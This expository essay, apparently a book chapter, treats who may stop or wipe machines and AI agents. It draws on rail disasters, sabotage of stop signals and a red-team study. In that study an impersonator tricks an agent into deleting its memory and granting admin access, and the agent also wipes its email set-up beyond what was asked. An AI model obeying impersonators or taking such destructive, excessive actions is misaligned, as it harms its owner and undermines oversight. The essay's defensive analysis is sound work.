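Almost the same thing happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, on a larger scale. Dirt and grinding paste had probably heated up on part of the train's braking system and caused the burning smell. A passenger pulled the alarm seconds after the train set off, and it stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel. According to RAIB, several things then went wrong:

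- The driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening some in the tunnel.
- The driver's first call to the control room went unanswered because the controller was dealing with another incident.
- Passengers heard no announcement for about four and a half minutes.
- A member of staff on the platform could have opened the doors from outside, but spent more than two minutes seeking permission.

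About 100 of the estimated 500 people on board got out through the gaps between the cars or windows passengers had smashed. A few reported minor injuries. The platform is only 3.7 metres wide, with tracks on both sides, but another train had pulled in opposite, which reduced the risk of a fall.

The rulebook already allowed station staff to open the doors without permission in an emergency. But it didn't define "emergency", and RAIB found no evidence that the staff member knew about this procedure, so the entitlement may have been of little use.

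In both cases the brake worked as intended, and the danger came from what happened in the next few minutes. If the driver had spoken to the passengers and staff had opened the doors at once, the needless stop might have been merely annoying. The harm from a needless stop therefore depends partly on how well the operator responds. The same applies to a robotaxi with locked doors, so a company that lets passengers stop the car should also make sure that they can get out or that somebody answers them quickly.

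In response to the Holland Park incident, London Underground added a scenario based on a suspected train fire to its driver training, but it dropped the scenario in 2016, before the driver at Clapham Common trained. By April 2025 it had satisfied the rail regulator on only one of the three recommendations that followed the Clapham Common incident, according to Stewart (2025), in *RAIB Report*.

### How needless alarms lead to missed ones

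Clapham Common staff received reports of smoke or a burning smell every week, usually caused by what they called "brake dust". When the passengers told the driver about smoke, the driver assumed it was brake dust again and did not make an emergency call. The driver was right that there was no fire, but missed the real danger, which was that people were about to break out of the train.

The same habit contributed to a disaster at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Perez recounts that several alarms warned the control room of high pressure, which the operators blamed on a long-standing problem with liquid in the vent pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

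The threshold rule treats each stop separately, so it leaves out how needless stops affect the response to later ones. If people keep pressing a robot's button for fun, its remote operator may begin to restart it without looking at the camera. The harm counted for a needless stop should therefore include the chance that someone will ignore a later stop that was needed. A delivery company could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to check the robot's surroundings before every restart, however many pranks there have been that day.

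### The shutdown at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles at the front and left one locomotive running, which kept air in the air brakes. He then took a taxi to his hotel.

Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes what happened next:

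1. At 11:40 p.m. someone reported that the train was on fire.
2. Firefighters used the locomotive's emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine and put out the fire. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed the railway's instructions.
3. The firefighters and a railway employee discussed the train with the company's traffic controller, then left.
4. With no locomotive running, air slowly leaked out of the brakes.
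5. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the middle of the town.

The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

This stop was not needless, because the locomotive was on fire. The simple threshold rule would have justified the firefighters' action, since the probability of danger was 100%. But the rule doesn't account for harm caused by the stop itself. If stopping the engine averts a harm H but causes another harm S, its net benefit is H minus S. When S is larger, stopping the engine that way is wrong, however certain the danger is.

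The firefighters could not easily have known this. The railway employee who met them was a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Someone who understood the brakes could have put out the fire the same way and then started another locomotive or set more hand brakes.

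The shutdown does not deserve all the blame. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) notes that investigators identified 18 contributing factors. According to a copy of the findings published by OKthePK, these included a failure to properly test whether the hand brakes alone could hold the train and a poor engine repair that led to the fire. If the engineer had set enough hand brakes, stopping the engine would have been harmless.

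Canadian regulators responded by changing how railways must secure a parked train. They did not restrict who could shut one down, which seems right, because firefighters need to be able to put out a burning engine. The railway was much better placed to make sure the train would stay still without power.

Outsiders can miss the same kind of dependence on an AI system. Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse, and the owner later gives it control of the freezers too. An outsider who sees it placing absurd orders could reasonably switch it off, and might not find out about the freezers until the food had spoiled. The owner could prevent this by giving the freezers a thermostat that works without the agent.

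### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

The 1,213 incidents that Perez studied come from the public AI Incident Database as of May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

The 80% in which nothing stopped the system amount to 972 incidents. Here is how the other 241 ended:

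| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after the bot began producing racist posts. The categories do not show how many stops bystanders made.

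Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. The balance depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
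| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

In 18 of the 51 physical cases where technology was missing, the system was a chatbot or something similar. The harm in those 18 was mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice, so a stop button for bystanders would not have helped.

People or safeguards stopped 32% of the systems that acted with little supervision, compared with 18% of those that did not act as agents at all. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He also warns that the two models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at identifying what had stopped a system.

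The 80% figure needs some care, because Perez did not count it as a stop if the owner withdrew a system after the harm was over. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in California and carried on with its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop". Successful stops are also probably under-reported.

The finding about legal authority is shakier. Perez's rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem, because he thought the main gap was the lack of a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those 249 as technical problems instead would lower the share with missing authority from 80% to about 41%. Perez acknowledges that some readers would classify many of them that way, since no technology can reliably screen out such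 content in advance.

The two models could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Where Perez had no better way to settle a disagreement, he chose the answer that was worse for his argument. Choosing the other answer would raise the share with no stop to about 86%.

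A more basic limitation is that the database records harms and near-harms involving AI systems, so it would usually leave out a case in which someone needlessly stopped a harmless one. It can show that missing stops are common among AI incidents, but not whether needless stops are rare or do little harm. Delivery companies could fill part of this gap by recording every press of a robot's stop button, the apparent reason and what happened next. A city could require them to publish those records as a condition of using its pavements.

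## Can the power to stop be kept from attackers?

Unlike a passenger who pulls an alarm by mistake, an attacker can choose the worst moment to stop a system and may want the harm that a needless stop causes. If a remote command can halt a fleet of delivery robots, an extortionist may threaten to send it on the busiest day of the year. Security specialists call such a stop denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to the people who rely on it.

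The obvious defence is to require anyone who sends a stop command to prove that they are entitled to stop the system. This keeps out many attackers, but in an emergency it can also block someone who should be obeyed.

### The stranger who copied the owner's name

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a small group of AI agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine. It had an email account and could run commands and edit its own files, including its instructions. People mostly talked to the agents through Discord, a chat service.

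One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. When someone else kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users, it refused and referred them to Chris. The stranger then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because every Discord account has a permanent ID, and Ash noticed that the ID hadn't changed.

The stranger then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and this time it relied on the name and the tone of the messages without checking the ID. On the stranger's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. It also changed its own name and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders it obeyed, but in the exchange they reproduce, it only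 prepares to shut down.

The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove a weakness exists.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but Ash could edit its instructions, so anyone who fooled it once could replace Chris's ID with their own. Perez argues that a stop has to depend on controls the agent cannot alter, because an instruction is only one of the things a model weighs. It would be better to put the check in the ordinary program that runs the model. That program could compare the requester's ID with the owner's and block the shutdown if they differed, whatever the stranger had persuaded the model to believe.

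Checking IDs would not have prevented another incident in the study. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server and told other users that it would no longer respond. Ash did this without mistaking Alex for its owner. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash to stay, and it did.

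Being wronged by an agent does not entitle someone to take it away from everyone else, though Alex's complaint was genuine and it was reasonable to ask Ash to remove the name.

An attacker may not need a stop command. One researcher overwhelmed an agent's email server by sending about ten messages with large attachments. Protecting the stop command does not prevent this kind of attack, which uses a channel that has to stay open for the agent to be useful.

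### Four attacks on four kinds of channel

Attackers have stopped or disabled much more important machines than Ash, and they got their commands accepted in different ways.

| Attack | Why the machines accepted the command | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish trains, 2023 | The radios did not check who was sending | Trains braked to a halt | Usually minutes, at worst a few hours |
| Triton, 2017 | Intruders had reached safety controllers that were open to reprogramming | A petrochemical plant shut down | Removing the malware and restarting the plant |
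| Viasat, 2022 | The commands came from inside the company's management network | Tens of thousands of modems went offline | A factory reset or a new modem |
| BrickerBot, 2017 | Many devices still had their factory passwords | Routers, cameras and other devices stopped working | Often a new device |

Polish trains carry radios that apply the emergency brake when they receive a signal called radio-stop. Late on 25 August 2023, somebody transmitted it near Szczecin and stopped more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS, a transport news site. Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways* explains that the system had no encryption or authentication, so the signal worked whether or not a railway worker sent it.

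More stops followed over the next few days. A Polish security official blamed Russia, working with Belarus, while a leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, over some of the later stops.

In a statement reported by Radio Kraków, the head of the rail network said that misuse of the signal was fairly common and never affected safety, and that it delayed passenger trains by anywhere from under a minute to a little over ten minutes. Poland's internal security agency (ABW) was much more worried about a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes a risk of a major transport disaster. Location may partly explain the difference. A brake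 that works as designed should not cause a crash, but passengers who lose patience and climb out of a train on a bridge are in danger.

Perez recounts that the Triton malware, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant, was built to reprogram the safety controllers that stop the plant in an emergency, and that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who controls these controllers can also prevent a necessary shutdown, which is worse than causing a needless one. The plant would seem to be running normally until it overheated and failed to shut down.

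The controllers had a physical key switch that should have blocked reprogramming during normal operation, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed it. A switch like this is a good defence because a remote intruder cannot turn it. But the plant's engineers have to walk to the controller each time they want to change something, so a busy engineer has a fairly good reason to leave reprogramming enabled.

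The attack on the satellite company Viasat began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intruders got into the network used to manage customers' modems and sent them ordinary management commands, which overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The effects spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, the maker of about 5,800 wind turbines lost its remote connection to them, although the turbines kept generating electricity. The United States, Britain and the EU later blamed Russia.

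Better checks inside each modem might not have stopped the attack, since the commands came from the place that was supposed to send them. The attack was so damaging because one intrusion could reach tens of thousands of modems at once.

In 2016 criminals hijacked huge numbers of badly protected cameras and routers and used them to overload websites. A program called BrickerBot later found devices like these and corrupted their memory so that nobody could hijack them. Its creator, who called himself Janit0r, claimed to be acting for the public good. He also claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of 2017, a figure nobody has confirmed.

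Janit0r was right that the devices were dangerous to other people, but their owners got no warning. He acknowledged that BrickerBot had been active on the network of Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, when its customers lost their connections in April 2017. He could not have known which of the routers he attacked provided somebody's only way to call for help. He also had nobody to check his judgement, unlike officials who remove malware with a court's permission.

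### What the Norwegian bus tests showed

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals and examined how their makers could access them remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or leave it unable to run. Fortune (2025) made a stronger claim, reporting that the test showed the manufacturer of the buses "could remotely turn them off".

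Ruter does not report that anyone stopped a bus this way, or that Yutong had ever tried to. The test did not show that Yutong could drive a bus from China, and it found no risk of the cameras sending pictures out, because they were not connected to the internet. The test is also not good evidence that Chinese buses are more exposed than European ones. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely, but it was three years older than the Yutong bus. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that other modern buses, including a new Mercedes model, also accept remote updates.

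Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said the unit that communicates with the outside world has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that the company sends updates only with the operator's approval. The two companies partly contradict each other, because a bus will soon stop if its battery is shut off, whatever its communications unit is connected to. Yutong's promise to ask for approval also does not stop an employee who breaks it, an intruder in the company's network or a government that orders the company to act.

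Ruter is now making that approval harder to bypass. The bus has only one connection to the outside, so it is easy to isolate, and Ruter can delay incoming signals long enough to inspect them. The delay is sensible for software updates, which can usually wait a day. But it would also hold up a genuine command from Yutong to shut off a battery that was about to catch fire.

### What a remote stop command must prove

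Suppose the remote operator of the shop's delivery robot wants to halt it from her desk. Before obeying, the robot's software should establish four things:

1. **Who sent the command.** The operator's computer signs the command with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature. A copied display name would be no use to an attacker.
2. **Whether the sender has the authority.** The robot checks whether the holder of that key may stop it. The police officer arrested in Poland could have proved that he was a police officer, but this would not have entitled him to stop trains by radio.
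3. **Whether the command is fresh.** An attacker might record a genuine stop command today and send it again tomorrow, signature included. The command therefore carries a number that the robot will accept only once, and a time after which it expires.
4. **What the command covers.** It should name one robot and one action, so that nobody can use it to halt the other robots or delete the shop's maps.

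*Agents of Chaos* describes a researcher who asked Ash, an AI agent she did not own, to delete a single email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it erased its whole local email set-up. Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall the set-up, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Limiting what a command covers is also the best protection when the other checks fail. A signature proves only that the sender has the key, which may be stolen. If Viasat's management commands had been limited to a few hundred modems at a time, with a second person approving each further batch, the intruders might have done far less damage. But the same limit would slow down a company that urgently needed to stop its whole fleet.

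### How the checks can block a rightful stop

Any of these checks can block a genuine command. The operator's key may be on a phone with a flat battery. The nearest police officer may come from another town and not be on the list. The robot's clock may be wrong, so a new command seems to have expired. Or the operator, in a hurry, may name robot 71 when she means robot 17.

Suppose each of the four checks wrongly rejects 1% of genuine stop commands, independently of the others. A genuine command then has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of passing all four, so the robot ignores about 4% of genuine commands. If obeying a genuine command averts an injury that would cost $50,000, the checks cost about $2,000 on average per genuine command.

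Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on how much harm an attacker could do without them. If a forged command stops one robot and delays a $5 parcel, the checks are worthwhile only if they prevent more than about 400 forged commands for every rightful stop. If a forged command stops 1,000 robots and does $5,000 of harm, they are worthwhile if they prevent more than two forged commands for every five rightful stops. The argument for authentication is therefore much stronger for commands that reach a whole fleet.

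Poland shows why a railway might tolerate an unprotected signal for so long. The head of the network said radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events. When two trains are heading for each other, someone needs a signal that every train obeys at once. Replacing the analogue radios would cost about 200 million złoty in total, he said, and every train operator would have to take part.

The change has been slow. Poland had planned to move almost entirely to authenticated digital radio by 2025, according to a WIRED report quoted by Ingram. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the digital system covered about 1,600 kilometres of line and that work was under way on about 13,800 kilometres. It said it could not give a completion date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Meanwhile, the network was replacing 500 old radios with ones that could use a signal that was harder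 to imitate.

During the changeover, some trains can still respond only to the old signal, so the railway has to keep using it, and attackers can use it too. If the railway dropped it early, a train with an old radio might miss a real alarm.

### When silence means stop

Some systems, such as the Spot robot, need no stop command because they halt when a regular "all clear" signal fails. Many industrial plants work in a similar way, and Perez notes that a loss of power or signal commonly drives the process towards its safe state. A cut cable or a crashed computer therefore cannot leave the machine running unsupervised.

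An attacker cannot easily forge a properly signed "all clear", but she can stop the robot by jamming the radio so that the signal never arrives. Signatures don't prevent this, because the robot receives nothing whether the signal is jammed or the operator has collapsed at her desk.

If the designers instead let the robot carry on when it loses contact, an attacker can use jamming to block genuine stop commands, which is worse. A machine controlled only by radio must therefore either stop when someone jams it or become impossible to stop remotely while the jamming lasts.

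Changing how long a machine waits before halting when it loses its signal does little to stop jamming. A longer wait makes accidental stops rarer, but an attacker can leave the jammer on until the machine halts. It also lets the machine travel further without a signal. At 6 km/h, a delivery robot covers 15 metres in nine seconds and less than 2 metres in one.

Whether a machine should stop when it loses contact with its supervisor depends on how dangerous it is when halted. A delivery robot stopped on a pavement is mostly a nuisance, so it should stop. An agent that dispatches ambulances should not shut down when somebody cuts its connection to a supervisor. It could carry on with the calls it already has, refuse to change its own settings, and hand new calls to staff who can work by telephone.

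A moving vehicle also has options between stopping dead and carrying on. A robotaxi that loses contact might slow down, leave the tram line and park, using only its own sensors. An attacker could still take it off the road, but could not choose the exact spot where it blocked a fire engine. Parking this way depends on the car's own software, so the car also needs a simpler brake in case that software fails.

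### An open button on the spot and locked commands from afar

A common compromise is to let anyone press a physical button on the machine but require authentication for remote commands, which could stop many machines at once. An attacker who needs two minutes to find and stop each delivery robot by hand would take more than 33 hours to stop 1,000 of them, and might be seen at each one, whereas a forged radio command might stop them all in a second.

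The two controls also back each other up. If jamming cuts off the remote operator, the pedestrian's button still works.

Perez points out that when everyone present is allowed to press a button, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. The robot could photograph whoever pressed it, but this might also deter someone who is rightly worried and doesn't want to be recorded. If a prank would only make a parcel late, it is probably better to accept a few anonymous pranks.

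Crowds are a harder problem. In 2024, men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo robotaxi by standing in front of it and harassed the woman inside. They didn't need a stop button, because the car would not drive into them. An outside button that kept the car halted after they stepped aside would have made her situation worse.

Removing the button would not have helped the passenger, and letting her override it could kill someone trapped under the wheels. It would be safer if each press opened a voice link to a remote operator, who could see the street, speak to the passenger and call the police. The operator could release the car once nobody was in its way. This works for one car, but might not if a hostile crowd stops fifty at once and only three operators are on duty.

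A delivery robot surrounded by thieves raises the same problem at lower stakes. The thieves can press the stop button and take the food, but the button gives them little extra power because they could also pick the robot up. A useful test for any open control is how much more an attacker can do with it than with her hands alone.

The compromise helps least with an agent that has no physical location. Ash's nearest equivalent to bystanders was the people in its chat channels, and anyone in the world could join them by opening an account. The same openness to strangers lets site owners halt agents with text on a web page.

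Distance helps protect a robot from attackers, and limiting what a stop covers can give an AI agent some of the same protection. If each person who receives an agent's messages can stop it only from dealing with them, an attacker who opens 1,000 fake accounts can stop it only from dealing with those accounts. Alex could have used such a stop to make Ash leave one researcher out of its posts, and the other users would not have noticed any change.

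If an agent is harming everyone, someone still has to be able to halt it entirely. No stranger can safely hold that power over a hosted agent, so it has to depend on a key, and the keyholder may be asleep or may have lost the key to an intruder. The owner therefore needs a second way to stop the agent that does not go through the agent itself. Chris, for example, could still reach the virtual machine on which Ash ran. If he could only have given orders by chat, the stranger who took over Ash would also have taken away his means of stopping it.

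## Should wiping require more authority than stopping?

Under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, anyone who can order a robot to wait can also order it to destroy itself. In his story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), some bullies order a robot called Andrew to take off his clothes and then take himself apart. He is saved when a member of the family he once served arrives. Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, explains why Andrew can't refuse. The first law forbids robots to injure a human or let one come to harm. The second requires them to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first. The third lets them protect themselves only if this conflicts with neither of the other laws, so Andrew can't disobey an order to save himself.

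Later in the story, legislators ban orders that harm robots. A stranger may still tell a robot to step aside but may no longer tell it to dismantle itself.

Even if robots have no feelings, it is reasonable to let many people stop a robot but very few wipe it. If a stranger stops the shop's delivery robot by mistake, someone can restart it, but if she wipes it, its street maps may be gone for good.

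### What a wipe adds to a stop

Once a robot has stopped, wiping it protects people only if the stop might fail. Suppose the shop's robot is standing at the kerb after rolling towards a child. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, q the probability that a dangerous robot will start again before anyone fixes it, and H the harm it would then do. Wiping the robot averts pqH of harm on average. It also destroys data worth L, which the shop loses whether or not the robot was dangerous. A wipe is therefore worthwhile only if:

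pqH > L

Suppose the maps are worth $20,000, an injury would cost $50,000 and the chance that the robot starts again is 1 in 1,000. Even if the robot is certainly dangerous, wiping it averts only $50 of expected harm. No amount of evidence about the danger would therefore justify a wipe, although a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury was enough to justify pressing the stop button.

If the robot were certain to start again (q = 1), wiping it would be worthwhile once p was above 40%. Someone who wants to wipe a stopped system should therefore have to show that the stop is likely to fail.

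Stopping an AI system also preserves evidence, as the preservation duties in the AI Kill Switch Act would. An engineer who examines the robot the next day may learn from its pictures that a child's balloon had covered the camera.

### A magnet over the heart

Doctors already distinguish between temporary and lasting shutdowns of implanted defibrillators, which deliver a shock when they detect a dangerously fast heartbeat. During an operation, interference from electrical instruments can be misread as such a heartbeat, and the resulting shock may make the patient move at a critical moment.

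Staff can prevent unwanted shocks from an implanted defibrillator by placing a magnet over it. In most models, this suspends the shocks only while the magnet stays there (Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022, *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*). The defibrillator still paces the heart if it beats too slowly, so the magnet turns off only the function causing trouble.

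Turning off an implanted defibrillator's shocks for good normally requires a specialist to reprogram the device. Doctors may do this for a dying patient, to spare them painful shocks. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* cites European guidance that this should follow a transparent and deliberate process, with a written record of the decision by the patient and the doctor. Pausing the shocks with a magnet requires no such process, because anyone can lift the magnet off again.

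*When the All-Purpose Tool Fails* (Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how reliably a magnet suspends a defibrillator's shocks. The researchers connected 15 defibrillators from five makers to a heart simulator, finished a routine electronic check of each device and then applied a magnet. The eight devices from Abbott, Boston Scientific, Medtronic and Microport suspended their shocks at once. The seven from Biotronik did not respond to the magnet for the first five to seven minutes after the check. They also turned their shocks back on after eight hours with the magnet still in place.

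The eight-hour limit protects a patient whose nurse forgets to remove the magnet, but it could also let the device give a dying patient a shock that everyone had agreed to prevent. An automatic time limit on a stop is useful when people are more likely to forget the stop than to need it for longer.

Doctors can make exceptions to the general rule by setting certain models to ignore magnets. On some Boston Scientific devices, they can also choose a setting that keeps the shocks off after the magnet is removed. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* describes this setting as potentially dangerous. A magnet brought near the patient by accident could then leave her unprotected, and she might not know.

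Even briefly suspending an implanted defibrillator with a magnet can kill a patient whose heart develops a dangerous rhythm during that time. Hospitals can accept this risk because staff are watching the patient and have another defibrillator nearby. A stranger who did the same thing on a bus would put the patient at much greater risk.

### Who may destroy a rocket

When a rocket veers towards a town, nobody can pause it in mid-air to investigate. The US Space Force therefore gives an officer the power to destroy the rocket, even if a private company owns it.

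Under a safety instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), the Mission Flight Control Officer or another designated representative may hold a rocket's countdown if the range's safety equipment does not meet the launch criteria, and the countdown can resume later. After launch, if the rocket relies on a destruct command from the ground, the Mission Flight Control Officer is the "sole decision-making authority" for ending the flight.

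The officer follows rules that safety staff write in advance. These rules should cover three situations:

- The point where the rocket would land if its engines stopped has crossed a limit called a destruct line.
- The rocket is flying so erratically that the officer judges it an unacceptable risk, even though it hasn't crossed a line.
- Nobody knows how the rocket is performing, and it could break the safety limits.

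The range must give the officer's commands priority over all others and record the officer's communications. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th Safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* explains that the destruct command disperses the fuel, so the rocket loses thrust and its debris falls within a controlled area.

Automatic systems are replacing the officer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, Colonel Pat Youngson describes a whole room of staff who would "turn a key and destroy the rocket". An automatic system carries the rules on board and applies them to data from the rocket's own sensors. For government launches, the safety office supplies the files containing those rules.

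Companies accept these controls as a condition of launching. According to the FAA (2025), a 1984 law gave it the power to license and regulate commercial launches, and it must use that power consistently with public safety.

Range safety shows that a power to destroy can be tightly limited and still be used quickly. The officer may have only seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, which is too little time to ask a court or get a second person's approval. The range therefore decides before launch who holds the power, which events justify using it and how to protect the destruct command.

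### The drone that obeyed the wrong command

On 29 March 1999, the US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk drone because it had not protected the drone's termination command well enough. A second team, more than 100 miles away, was testing the termination signal for a later flight. The drone received that signal and could not distinguish it from one meant for its own test. It shut down its engine, erased classified data and dived into the California desert, according to Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers*.

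The second team was at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Flight International reports that the two test ranges did not have to coordinate their radio frequencies day to day, and that a drone flying so high was more likely to pick up signals from both.

*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists the crash and the accidental termination of a Strategic Target System in November 2001 among the events that led NASA and the Air Force to develop encrypted termination commands. The first flight with production equipment took place in July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash.

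When someone misused Poland's unprotected radio-stop signal, the trains could start again, usually within minutes, but the destroyed Global Hawk could not fly again. A destructive command therefore needs authentication much more than an ordinary stop does. Authentication also does less harm for a destructive command, because no passer-by would need to send one in an emergency.

### Orders to delete a model

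US regulators have required companies to wipe AI models, although they did so to deal with past wrongdoing rather than an emergency.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC accused it of turning on face recognition by default for most users and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos. It also had to delete any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021).

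The legal basis was section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. Locking the models away would have stopped their use for a time, but Everalbum would still have owned something valuable that it had built by misleading people. That is a reasonable ground for deletion even if the models put nobody in danger.

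In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using such technology for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, it also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

The FTC's power had several limits:

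- Rite Aid had to do the deleting itself. The FTC did not send commands to the company's computers.
- Rite Aid had time to do it carefully. HIPAA Journal reports that it had 45 days to delete its photos and videos, and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and tell them to delete their copies.
- The FTC depended on the company's word. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC’s Rite Aid settlement* notes that Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion in writing, but it is hard to prove that no copy survives.
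- The settlement bound Rite Aid and not the third parties, so a supplier that ignored its instruction might have kept the images.

Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could force a company to delete a model. The FTC sensibly investigated while the evidence still existed and sought deletion only afterwards.

### When police delete software from private computers

Police have also wiped malware from the computers of people who had done nothing wrong and often did not know it was there.

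The Emotet malware spread through emails and let other criminals install ransomware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, then used the servers to send the infected computers a replacement file. The file cut the malware off from the criminals at once and uninstalled it on 25 April.

The BKA justified redirecting the malware as a way to secure evidence and let owners clean their systems. Some German lawyers questioned whether a power to collect evidence allowed police to change software on private computers, especially as many of them were abroad. The deletion left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed, and criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November.

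The US government had a clearer legal basis when it removed PlugX, malware used by hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state. Federal rules let a judge issue a warrant for remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. From August 2024 the FBI obtained nine such warrants, the last of which expired in early January 2025. It used them to delete PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States, after testing that the delete command would not affect the computers' normal functions or collect people's files. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

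A private company could have done this earlier. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address from which one version of PlugX took its instructions. Tens of thousands of infected computers contacted the address every day, and Sekoia worked out how to make the malware delete itself. But it did not own the computers, so it left the decision to the authorities in each country. Janit0r faced a similar choice when he found insecure routers, and he disabled them without asking anybody.

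Sekoia had in effect already paused the malware, because the hackers could no longer send it instructions through that address. But anyone else who gained control of the address could have taken over the infected computers. Under the rule above, q was high, and L was close to zero because the owners had no use for the malware. Few AI systems meet both conditions, since a shop usually wants to keep its robot's software.

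### What AI companies tell their models

AI developers have started to build a similar asymmetry into their instructions to models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock a behaviour than to requests that it be more careful.

For example, suppose a business allows Claude to swear, and a message in the user's part of the conversation claims to come from the business and asks Claude not to. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user had asked. There is little need to check who sent the message, since a false request for caution does little harm here. If the message claimed to lift a ban on swearing, Claude should be much more suspicious.

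Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for a human to confirm is usually most worthwhile then. However, Claude does not have to obey every stranger who asks it to stop. It should treat instructions in an email or on a web page as information, so a stranger's request may give it a reason to reconsider.

The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025 rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text in web pages, files and tool outputs has no authority by default. OpenAI also asks its models to limit side effects and to be especially careful about those that are hard to reverse. So whether a model should follow a request depends largely on who made it, and whether it should check first depends partly on how easily the action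 can be undone.

A destructive request can sound cautious, as in "Protect our customers' privacy by deleting all their records." A model should therefore judge a request by what carrying it out would do.

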